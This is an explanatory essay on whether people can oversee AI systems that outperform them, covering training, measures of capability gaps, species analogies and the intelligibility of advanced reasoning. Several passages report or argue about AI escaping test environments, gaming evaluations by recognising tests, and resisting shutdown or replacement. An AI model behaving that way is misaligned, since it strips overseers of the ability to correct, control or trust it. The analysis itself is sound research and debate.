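# Human oversight of AI systems more capable than their overseers: how the size of the capability gap matters

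## What human oversight of an AI system consists of

In human oversight of an AI system, people evaluate what the system does and correct, stop or retrain it when they judge that necessary. In many current uses, the overseer can do the task at least as well as the system. For example, a senior radiologist who audits a program that checks head scans for bleeding could have read the scans herself.

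That does not hold for every task. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, and sometimes outdid human experts. Whether people can oversee systems that surpass them may depend on the capability gap, which is how far the system's ability exceeds the overseer's on a stated task and measure.

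### How a model is trained

This question arises most sharply for systems built on large language models, which are programs that produce text, computer code or commands to other software. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set by training rather than by hand. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts the next word or word fragment across a huge body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. After this stage, the model can continue almost any text but has had little training in answering questions helpfully or refusing harmful requests.

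Later stages supply that push through ratings. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a person or an automated system rates them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better answer from each pair. Because human rating is slow and expensive, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would pick. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and in the usual formula the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). This probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A scores one point higher. The training algorithm then adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ratings can also come from another AI model that applies written guidelines or, where the task allows it, from an automatic test, such as checking whether a program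 runs and gives the right output.

Retraining a model means running more of this process with new examples or new ratings. Editing one bad answer leaves the weights unchanged, so the model may well make the same mistake again. Retraining changes the weights, which affects how the model responds even to requests that nobody has looked at, for better or worse. It also trains the raters' errors into the model. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training will make the model more confident without making it more accurate.

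### Four acts of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means checking the system's behaviour and output against some benchmark. Intervention covers everything from changing a single output to redesigning the system. That category is too broad here, because a person may be competent to stop a system but not to retrain it. It is better to separate four acts: evaluating an output or a plan, correcting or stopping the system, retraining it, and deciding whether to deploy it.

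The framework's main example, the program that checks head scans for bleeding, involves all of them. A radiologist judges whether a flagged scan was flagged correctly. If it wasn't, she overrides the flag and changes the report. If wrong flags keep coming, the clinical lead can suspend the program for the affected conditions. If aggregated results show that accuracy has drifted, a developer can retrain the model. A governance committee decides which groups of patients the hospital uses the program for.

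These acts run on different timescales and require different knowledge. To evaluate one output, the radiologist needs a view on that scan. To suspend the program, the clinical lead needs only a good enough reason for alarm, which a run of complaints might provide. Retraining requires ratings that are sound on average over many cases, so a few bad ones matter less. The committee has the hardest forecasting job of the four because it has to estimate how the program will behave on future patients.

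*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for technical and operational measures that act before or during a system's use, and "oversight" for governance and for review after the fact. It calls the two together "supervision", which is roughly what most people mean by human oversight. Under these definitions, oversight can prevent harm only through some form of control. For example, red-teaming, in which testers probe a system for faults before release, prevents harm only if somebody then fixes the faults or holds the system back.

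### What makes oversight more than a formality

To be effective, a human overseer of an AI system needs relevant information, the competence to judge it, enough time, the authority to act, and a means of acting that changes the outcome. A person can be called an overseer without having any effect. Manheim and Homewood describe automated processes in which someone's whole job is to approve a decision the computer has already made, which gives the process "a veneer of human oversight".

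An overseer first needs information, because she cannot react to warning signs that never reach her. Gaube and colleagues list relevant signs, including outputs that deviate from the expected pattern, estimates of the system's confidence, and mismatches between the cases it trained on and the cases it now meets. Monitoring gets worse when such signs are hidden, late or scattered over several computer systems. The overseer must also notice the signs and interpret them correctly, which are separate requirements in the framework.

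Overseers need competence to interpret what they review correctly, and a capability gap affects this part of oversight most directly. According to Manheim and Homewood, a human reviewer can miss a mistake through ordinary fallibility or because they lack the understanding needed to find that type of mistake. Adding reviewers helps with ordinary fallibility, but it makes up for missing understanding only if at least one of them has that understanding. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer independently overlooks one error in five through inattention. Two reviewers would then both overlook 4% of errors, and three would all overlook fewer than 1%. But if none of them could recognise a certain kind of error, ten reviewers would overlook it as surely as one.

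Some systems act too fast for even a competent person to supervise. Manheim and Homewood give the example of the electronics that regulate fuel injection in a car, for which engineers set the permitted limits beforehand. They also argue that watching a language model change the code of a complex program is not meaningful oversight, because often even the program's own developers do not understand what a change will affect. Tests can still catch errors in such code, and sometimes a formal guarantee can rule them out.

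Organisations can take away an overseer's authority or means to intervene without changing her formal role. She may be allowed to override the system but have a productivity target that rewards her for accepting its output quickly. Or an intervention may be formally available but cost too much or come too late. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight under such conditions becomes symbolic, creating an illusion of control and leaving the overseer to take the blame when something goes wrong, even though she could not influence the design.

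Manheim and Homewood suggest a crude measure of oversight for when no better one is available: coverage × detection × remediation. If reviewers look at half of a system's outputs, spot 40% of the errors in them and repair 90% of what they spot, they correct 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 18%, of all errors. Reviewing every output would double that to 36%. Even if they also repaired every error they spotted, they would correct only 40%, because they would still miss the rest. The measure has a serious weakness, since it counts a typing error and a fatal misdiagnosis equally, but it shows why Manheim and Homewood regard the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight.

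Human overseers can also become worse at detection. People who hand a task to an AI system practise it less and get less feedback on their own judgment, and Gaube and colleagues note that the expertise needed for oversight can erode as a result, even in safety-critical work. A capability gap may therefore widen even if the AI system does not improve.

European law makes several of these conditions legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, which includes understanding their capacities and limits, interpreting their output correctly, overriding it, and halting the system in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*). An amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed this requirement. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), most of the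 high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

Read literally, Article 14 does not allow a high-risk system that nobody could effectively oversee. It is unclear how much this will matter for the most capable systems. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that AI agents, which pursue complex goals over many steps with little supervision, do not necessarily count as high-risk under the Act. They also think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to agents, because developers intend them to work largely without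 people.

### The claim that a large gap makes human judgment irrelevant

Chan and colleagues, who write about AI systems that do AI research, define an oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. This is different from the capability gap, though a change in one may well change the other. They give reasons why the oversight gap could shrink or grow as systems become more capable. More capable systems might make fewer errors than people do, which would reduce the need for oversight. AI systems also leave extensive logs that an auditor can read, and people can monitor them continuously in a way that nobody would accept for human staff. But automated researchers could produce work faster than anyone can review it, and results that rest on unfamiliar mathematics could be harder to follow. Chan and colleagues propose ways to measure these effects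 and do not claim to know which will be larger.

A more sweeping argument holds that past some point the balance no longer matters, because human judgment has dropped out of the process altogether. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Oversight requires someone to judge the system's work.
2. Judging the work requires ability near the system's own.
3. A sufficiently superior system has no human overseer with that ability.
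4. Therefore human judgment becomes irrelevant to the oversight of such a system.

Each step sounds reasonable when read quickly, and each is open to a different sort of doubt.

Whether oversight requires judging the work depends partly on what counts as oversight. The requirement applies to evaluation, but less obviously to other acts of oversight. A committee could refuse to deploy a system because its members do not understand it, and an operator could shut one down because an alarm went off. Engineers who set hard limits for a fuel injector do not assess each injection. This leaves a conceptual doubt about how much of what people want from oversight they would still get if they could no longer assess the work itself.

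Checking an answer may take less skill than finding it, at least for some kinds of task. Overseers can also use automatic tests, formal proofs, or other AI systems that debate the answer. Researchers can use experiments and mathematics to study when checking is easier, how much each method helps, and whether it remains reliable when the overseer cannot understand the helper. The answers may differ from one method to the next.

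The premise about sufficiently superior systems is weak because "sufficiently" is ambiguous. If it means "so superior that no person could judge the work", the premise is true by definition but leaves open whether such a system will ever exist. If it means superior by a measurable amount, the premise is a forecast, and whether it holds depends on how far the best human performance on the task can be exceeded and whether the overseers also improve. Both could vary a great deal between tasks such as arithmetic and corporate strategy.

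Even if all the premises hold, what follows most directly is that people would judge such a system's work badly, which is a much weaker claim than that their judgment would be "irrelevant". The verdicts of a judge who is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions still give some information, and training can use a great many of them. Superior ability may also not settle some questions, such as what the people affected want the system to do.

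None of these doubts is a reason for confidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a mostly conceptual preprint, makes the sensible point that control can be inadequate long before AI surpasses people in every domain, because even quite limited systems are hard to manage when organisations deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. Even if the irrelevance argument fails, the overseers of a much weaker system could still lack the time or authority to do their job.

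## Capability gaps, and what makes a gap bounded or unbounded

The size of a capability gap is defined only for a particular task and a particular way of measuring performance on it. A pocket calculator is far better than any accountant at long division but can't do most of an accountant's job. AI agents' abilities also vary from task to task, even within one line of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, working on their own, succeed 79% of the time at monitoring a training run, 35% of the time at launching one, and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A single figure for the gap between these agents and OpenAI's staff would hide those differences.

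The choice of measure can also make a gap look bounded or unbounded. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability, meaning a scale on which each unit stands for the same improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same rise in temperature. Suppose an overseer can do one-hour tasks, while three successive AI systems can do two-hour, four-hour and eight-hour tasks. Measured in hours, the gap widens from one to three to seven. Measured in doublings, it widens by one each time. On a test with a maximum score of 100%, it can never exceed 100 percentage points, however capable the systems become.

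### Elo ratings

Chess has one of the best-established measures of relative skill. The Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, is a number that rises when a player does better than expected against other rated players and falls when she does worse. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 50%. If A is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and her expected score is 1/11, or about 9%. If she is 800 points behind, the exponent is 2 and her expected score is 1/101, or about 1%. The formula has the same shape as the one that reward models use to predict which answer a person will prefer. Only the units differ, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

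Only the differences between chess ratings are meaningful, and only among players who have faced the same opponents, directly or through others. Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882 comes from games against other people, while the best chess programs are rated above 3500 based mostly on games against other programs. The gap of more than 600 points between them is therefore a rough guess at best.

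Elo ratings predict who will win a contest, but an overseer needs to know how well they can judge the stronger player's moves. A club player who would lose a hundred games in a row to a chess program can still confirm that its moves were legal and that it delivered checkmate, though she probably can't tell whether its twentieth move was the best one available. Elo ratings don't measure either ability. A researcher would have to test her judgment of the moves directly, for example by showing her pairs of moves and counting how often she picks the better one.

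### The length of task a system can complete

The best-known measure for AI agents is the length of task they can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on each task, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. A four-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them in much less than four hours.

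OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes in that work, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By the spring of 2026, METR was running short of tasks that were long enough. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the same model's horizon was four hours at the stricter 80% success level.

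In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Their update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

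METR lists other limits. Most tasks in its standard suite come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The people it times have little background knowledge of the tasks, so they resemble new hires more than experienced staff. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR (2026) also found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat.

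Two reanalyses test how reliable the numbers are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. People often read the scale as if its steps were equal, which is the problem Lewis describes.

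Naam mainly objects that the benchmark overstates what agents do in practice. He estimates that the real research tasks AI completes 80% of the time are about nine minutes long inside Google and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure himself. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the discrepancy comes from timing different people, since an expert who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time that METR's testers need. Even if the METR-based estimates were divided by ten to account for this, they would still be three to four times as long as Naam's.

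For oversight, a more basic drawback of the time horizon is that it cannot measure how far a system surpasses people. A system with a four-hour horizon has not surpassed people on four-hour tasks, because skilled people completed most of those tasks, which is how METR knows their length. The system may be faster and cheaper but fail half the time. A task that no person can do has no human completion time, so it cannot be placed on the scale.

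### Computing power

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, measures that work without reference to people. It counts the steps a computation needs as the size of the problem, *n*, grows. Theorists usually model a limited overseer as one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. They can then let the system she oversees take unlimited steps.

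With *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million steps, which a computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. Trying every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices takes 2^100 steps, or about 40 trillion years on the same machine, and each further choice doubles the time. The gap between a party that can perform only *n*³ steps and one that can perform 2^*n* grows without limit as problems get larger.

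Even this gap does not rule out oversight. For some problems, theorists have proved that a limited judge can reliably check the claims of an all-powerful prover. But the theorems apply only to problems that someone can state exactly, which excludes much of what people would want a very capable system to do.

### Four meanings of "bounded"

A gap may be bounded because the task has a ceiling. A system's lead over the best person cannot exceed the headroom, which is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance. If the headroom is large, the gap can still be far too wide for the overseer to cope with.

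Some people call a capability gap bounded when each step between successive systems is limited, but this does not limit the total gap. If each system is 80 Elo points stronger than the one before, its predecessor has an expected score of 39% against it. After ten such steps the gap is 800 points, and the original system's expected score against the latest is about 1%. Small steps therefore help the human overseers at the start of the chain only if each system can reliably oversee the next on their behalf.

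The gap also stays bounded if the overseer improves along with the system. Training and experience make people better slowly, and tools can do so faster, particularly if the tools are AI systems. But then the overseer has to rely on her tools, and Gaube and colleagues warn that her own skill may decline as she uses them.

None of these conditions ensures that the overseer can evaluate the system independently, which is Tony Rost's test. Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, asks how institutions could hold a far more capable AI system to account if it had a role in government. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), he calls a capability asymmetry "radical" when the overseeing body can no longer evaluate the system independently well enough to sustain the usual checks on power. Otherwise, the asymmetry is bounded. He treats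 the change from bounded to radical as gradual, with no sharp threshold.

On this definition, the size of the gap matters only through its effect on the overseer. The same system could be radically superior to a parliamentary committee but not to a well-staffed regulator. The definition leaves open whether any system will ever fit it, as does "sufficiently superior" in the irrelevance argument.

David Manheim, co-author of *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describes two possibilities for how well people could understand superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). It might stay within what people can follow, much as spectators can follow a game between superhuman chess programs, or its abilities might grow until people cannot understand what it does. Manheim is unsure which is right and suspects that the answer varies by field.

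Manheim's cases only partly overlap with Rost's test. A patient can see that a drug has cured her without understanding its chemistry, and a spectator can follow every move of a chess game without knowing which move was the mistake. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is opaque because people lack the tools to inspect it, which better tools could fix, from reasoning that is incomprehensible even with full access, and only the latter fits Manheim's second case.

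### Tic-tac-toe, chess and an economy

The capability gap in tic-tac-toe is bounded in all four senses. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the game as an example of a task that people already do almost perfectly. Two players who make no mistakes always draw, so even unlimited computing power gives no advantage against a careful adult. Every system has the same low ceiling, so the steps between systems are also limited and the overseer doesn't need to improve. She can also evaluate the play independently, because the game has only 5,478 possible positions and she could, with patience, check the system's choice in each.

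In chess, the gap is bounded in some senses but not in others. The rules force every game to end eventually, so there is a best possible way to play. Nobody knows how close today's programs are to it, but people are clearly a long way below. The gap has also widened. Carlsen's record rating, set in 2014, is only 31 points above the rating Garry Kasparov reached in 1999, while programs gained several hundred points over roughly the same years. People can still evaluate results independently, but often not single moves, and even a grandmaster may need a second program to tell her which of two moves was better. An overseer therefore has nearly all the evidence she needs to judge whether the program wins, but very little of her own if she must approve each move in advance. Manheim uses chess as an example of superhuman work that people can follow, though some endgames are poor examples of this.

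Running an economy doesn't even have an agreed measure of success. Growth, employment, stable prices and a fair distribution of income can conflict, and people weigh them differently. An AI system that looked only slightly better than its predecessor on one measure might be much better or worse on another. Physical resources presumably limit how well an economy can do, but no one knows where that limit is. That leaves improving the overseers and evaluating the system independently. Central banks show how both can work when the gap is modest. As Rost describes it, legislators let specialists set monetary policy, but with help from staff economists they can tell whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. They can do this even if the bank explains its decisions badly.

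Rost argues that these checks would fail together if a far more capable AI system took over this work. The legislators might see that prices were stable but be unable to tell whether the system's policy was the reason. They might not understand its testimony, and would have no sound basis for deciding when to replace it. The system might also influence the statistics they used to judge it. His argument is conceptual, and he allows that the outlook would improve if several systems checked one another or if a system worked only in areas where people can assess outcomes. People can assess whether inflation stays near 2% much more easily than whether the economy is run well, even if the same system does both.

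## Comparisons between humans and other species

Many people who expect oversight to fail once AI systems far surpass their overseers argue from animals. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People control the fate of gorillas, chimpanzees and ants because people are more intelligent.
2. A superintelligence would surpass people as far as people surpass those animals.
3. Therefore people would not control a superintelligence.

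Some writers who use this argument mean that people would lose a conflict with such a system, while others mean that people could not judge its work. Either claim could be true without the other. An employer would lose a fight with her bodyguard, but she can tell whether he turns up on time. A patient may be unable to tell whether a surgeon's plan is sound but still be free to refuse the operation. The irrelevance argument depends on the claim that people could not judge the system's work.

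### Losing a conflict, or failing to judge

According to Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell coined the argument's usual name, the "gorilla problem". In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that intelligence gives people power over other species and that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence. He concludes that people therefore need to solve the problem of how to retain power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves.

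The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that the fate of humanity would likewise depend on what a superintelligence did. The outcome could still be good, as it is for gorillas in a well-run reserve.

In his essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein bunched near the left end and a long empty stretch to their right. He argues that Einstein seems far above the village idiot only because people spend their lives among other people. In his view, the two have almost the same brain design, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. If people stood in the same relation to two superintelligent systems, they couldn't tell which gave the better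 advice.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, makes claims about both power and understanding. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he told reporters that people would not keep control of AI systems by "just outthinking them". That October, at a science festival in Tenerife, he illustrated a loss of power by remarking that people think themselves more intelligent than chickens and therefore grant chickens no rights. A day earlier he had illustrated a limit on understanding by comparing people with rats, which will never understand prime numbers, and warned that machines might come to understand things that human brains cannot (Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre…?*).

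### Whether intelligence explains human dominance

The premise that intelligence gives people control over other species fits gorillas better than it fits most animals. Gorillas are large, few and slow to breed, so they are much easier to wipe out. A reader's comment in the online magazine The Argument cites *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria, which people would like to eradicate but are nowhere near eradicating. The United States also failed to eradicate the red imported fire ant after years of trying.

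Mosquitoes survive alongside people but cannot correct anything people do. Their survival is therefore not evidence that people could oversee a superintelligence, because overseeing one would be much harder than surviving alongside it.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, but that doesn't help the chimpanzees. Russell also thinks that a single scale doesn't fit AI, and he doesn't expect AI to overtake human intelligence at a single moment. His reply shows that a species can lead in one ability and still lose control of its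 future. It doesn't establish which abilities decided the outcome, and so which ones should cause alarm in an AI system.

Culture may have mattered more than individual brainpower. Transpolitica lists technology, numbers and cunning as the three things that let people overcome stronger animals, and only cunning is a property of a single brain. Bostrom's figures also support this view. He estimates that in early prehistory, human productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to support one million more people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, after the spread of farming, the same growth took two centuries, and in the modern economy it takes ninety minutes. Growth on this measure has therefore become more than a million times faster since 5000 BC, while human brains have hardly changed.

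If culture explains most of human dominance, an AI system that can outthink any one person does not yet have the advantage over humanity that humanity has over gorillas. To gain it, the system would have to outdo a whole civilisation, including its archives, laboratories, police forces and other AI systems.

Bostrom (2009) replies in a short essay, also called *Superintelligence*, that human brains made complex social organisation and accumulated knowledge possible. In the book he adds that small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many distinctively human abilities in highly developed form, and that chimpanzees and dolphins do not match them even after intensive training by people. So culture needs a brain that can absorb it. This is a persuasive explanation of why apes have not accumulated knowledge as humans have. But Bostrom also calls the original human advantage "modest" and says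 that it compounded over generations, which concedes much of the objection.

The objection is less reassuring about AI than it first seems, because language models learn from human text and so start with much of what people took millennia to work out. Bostrom notes that software can be copied quickly and that digital minds could pass on new skills by exchanging files. A million copies might soon know whatever one of them had learned. But culture could also help the overseers. Unlike gorillas, which cannot learn from human libraries, people could read and use at least some of what AI systems discover. That would make them better overseers and slow the growth of the gap.

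### Whether the gap would be as wide

Yudkowsky's scale measures distance in brain design, but an overseer needs to know about performance. The scale makes it easy to imagine a system as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. When Yudkowsky showed it at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged much further to the right.

Hofstadter is right on some measures. A casual chess player rated 800 is about 2,100 points below Carlsen's record, roughly three times the estimated gap between Carlsen and the best programs. Yudkowsky also admits that he took the examples at the far end of his scale from science fiction, and that fiction is not evidence. A very wide gap is still possible, but the diagram gives little reason to expect any particular width.

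Animals lack most of the means of oversight that people have. Unlike a chimpanzee, a casual player can learn a game's rules and see who won. A gorilla can show that it dislikes something, but it can't write down what it wants from a forestry ministry, compare the ministry's promises with the results, or follow a proof line by line. Bostrom himself lists the lack of complex language and the very limited capacity for abstract reasoning among the ways other animals differ from people.

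People judged Einstein's theory of gravity by testing one of its predictions. In 1919 astronomers measured how far the Sun's gravity bent starlight during an eclipse. Einstein's theory predicted about twice the bending that Newton's did, and the measurements were closer to Einstein's figure. Newspaper readers had to trust the astronomers, but they could understand the result without following the mathematics.

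*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) makes a related objection, that conceptual tools let people understand future intelligences far better than chimpanzees understand people. The essay uses the speed of light to set a limit on communication between giant computers around different stars, and evolutionary theory to predict competition inside them. Chimpanzees can hardly understand human politics or science that well. But someone could know a system's physical limits very well and still not know whether its advice on interest rates was good.

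Bostrom suspects that there are problems no number of people could solve by working together. He describes them as having many interdependent parts and no independently verifiable solution steps, and suggests that some kinds of strategy, art and scientific discovery may be like this. If he is right, the comparison with animals is most worrying for such tasks and least worrying where people can check each step. People also disagree about whether human understanding has a fixed limit.

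Chimpanzees are much cleverer than antelopes but don't control what happens to them, so a large gap in intelligence doesn't always produce dominance. Humans may dominate other species because the gap is wider, or because they crossed a threshold, such as language, beyond which knowledge builds up. Dominance on this scale has happened only once, so nobody can tell which explanation is right. If a threshold explains it, people have already crossed it, and an AI system far more capable than people would need some new advantage, comparable to language, to control what happens to people as people control what happens to gorillas.

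Bostrom thinks an AI could have an advantage over humans like the one language gave humans over other species. He argues that human talents depend partly on specialised brain circuits. For example, people with congenital amusia cannot recognise simple tunes, although they think normally in most other ways. There may therefore be talents that no human has. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show that any missing talent would matter as much as language did.

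### Gorillas did not build people

Gorillas had no say in what human beings would be like. According to Campanella (2024), their ancestors gave rise to the human lineage "by pure chance" around ten million years ago. AI developers, by contrast, choose the training data and the ratings, try a model on thousands of test cases, and can run the same test on identical copies. They can read every weight, although they understand only a little of what the weights do. They also decide whether to release the model. A better comparison would be with gorillas that had bred humans for gentleness and could examine each generation before releasing it.

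Bostrom anticipates this objection. People "get to build the stuff", he writes, and in principle they could build a superintelligence that protected human values. But he thinks they would probably get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences. His reply doesn't cover corrections that people make before a system is both unfriendly and strong enough to resist. Developers may get many chances to learn from faults if capability grows gradually and the faults show up in weaker systems, but they may get only one if capability jumps.

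A stronger reply is that training gives developers less control than an engineer has over a bridge. Raters reward the behaviour they see. Hinton warns that a system might recognise a test and change its behaviour to pass, a "Volkswagen effect" named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. According to Egan, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had escaped their test environments and broken into other systems. Those models were not superintelligent, and their developers had all the advantages that gorillas lacked.

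The fact that people design AI systems also affects whether humans and AI would come into conflict. Gorillas are declining largely because people want their land, but the species comparison doesn't explain why a superintelligence would want something incompatible with human interests. Russell gives a reason, arguing that a system with a fixed objective would act to prevent its own shutdown because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Since people can't specify their objectives completely and correctly, a system that relentlessly pursued a specified objective could do great harm.

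But Russell blames this outcome on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective. He proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. He acknowledges that this would take substantial work on the foundations of the field. If it succeeded, a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still accept correction, so on his account the gorillas' fate is a warning about bad design as much as about a large capability gap.

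### Infants, patients and clients

In August 2025, Hinton called a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*. A mother is far more capable than her baby, but its crying can determine what she does because instinct pushes her to respond. Hinton wants developers to give AI systems an equally deep concern for people.

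Hinton also has an answer to the worry that such a system could rewrite its own code and remove that concern. A mother might long to sleep while her baby cries, he says, but she would not want to lose the instinct that keeps her awake, because she knows the baby would suffer. This answer assumes the system already has that concern. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton does not know how to build it technically, and he described the proposal to a Toronto audience as "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit, in *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*).

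Even if developers succeeded, the result would be care, which is different from oversight. A baby can signal distress, but it can't evaluate its treatment, retrain its mother or choose another one. Hinton seems to accept this. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying that you can fire an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother". The mother also decides which complaints to act on, and she will hold a screaming baby still for a vaccination. Pets are in much the same position. Many live very well because their owners love them, but they have no say in whether they are neutered.

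The mother-and-baby model makes human judgment more important before the capability gap opens. While they could still correct the system, developers would have to establish that its concern for people was real.

Relationships between experts and the people they serve offer another model. Patients can refuse surgery and clients can dismiss their lawyers, although few of them could do the expert's job. Hinton could fairly answer that these gaps are much smaller and mostly confined to one specialism. The examples are still useful because the weaker party keeps some formal authority. The law supports that authority, as do the expert's dependence on the people she serves and the motives she shares with them.

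Dependence is the part of the comparison that applies best to today's AI systems. They need electricity, chips and data centres that people run, so people can cut off a system even when they cannot evaluate its work. That leverage weakens if AI systems take over running the equipment, or if hospitals and power grids come to rely on AI systems so heavily that switching those systems off would do serious harm.

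The law used to hold people accountable applies only partly to AI systems. A court can't imprison a program, though it can fine the company that runs it. A court that punishes a negligent surgeon relies on other surgeons to recognise the negligence and on a state strong enough to enforce the verdict. If no person could recognise a superintelligent system's negligence, the expert witnesses would have to be other AI systems.

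If the stronger party shared the weaker party's motives, that would be the most durable support, because it wouldn't depend on the weaker party having any power. Most surgeons want their patients to recover, and they know from their own lives what a patient would mind losing. An AI system has not lived a human life, so any concern it had for people would have to come from training.

The comparison with other species is a good reason not to count on outwitting a superintelligence, and Russell is right that sceptics have to explain why such a system would stay under human control. But the comparison does not show that a conflict would arise, or how large a capability gap would make control impossible. It is least reliable for predicting whether people could judge the system's work, because people would use language, records and experiments, which gorillas lack. How much these would help depends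 on whether a superintelligence could reach conclusions that people could not understand from any explanation.

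## Whether people can understand what a far more capable system does

Rost distinguishes two reasons a person may fail to understand a system: its reasoning may be opaque to her, or she may find it incomprehensible even with full access to it.

COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is an example of an opaque system. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it in sentencing, provided they received warnings about its limits. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and researchers later found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers with only a little information. Judges still couldn't inspect how it calculated its estimates, because the developer claimed the method as a trade secret.

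A system can be opaque even if it is no more capable than people. Secrecy, poor tools and design choices can all hide its reasoning, and people can change any of these without changing the system's ability. But if the reasoning uses ideas that no human mind can hold, reading every step would not help an overseer understand it. Of these problems, only the incomprehensible reasoning would result from the capability gap itself.

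Rost expects a trade-off between how capable a system is and how well people can understand it. He argues that if a system's advantage comes from mental operations that people cannot perform, it would lose that advantage by reasoning only in terms that people can follow. But a system could also outdo people by reading more, forgetting less and making fewer mistakes, while taking only steps that a patient reader could follow. Rost says that a judge's 200-page opinion is accessible in principle to a diligent reader. An opinion of a hundred million pages would be accessible in the same sense, but nobody could finish reading it in a lifetime.

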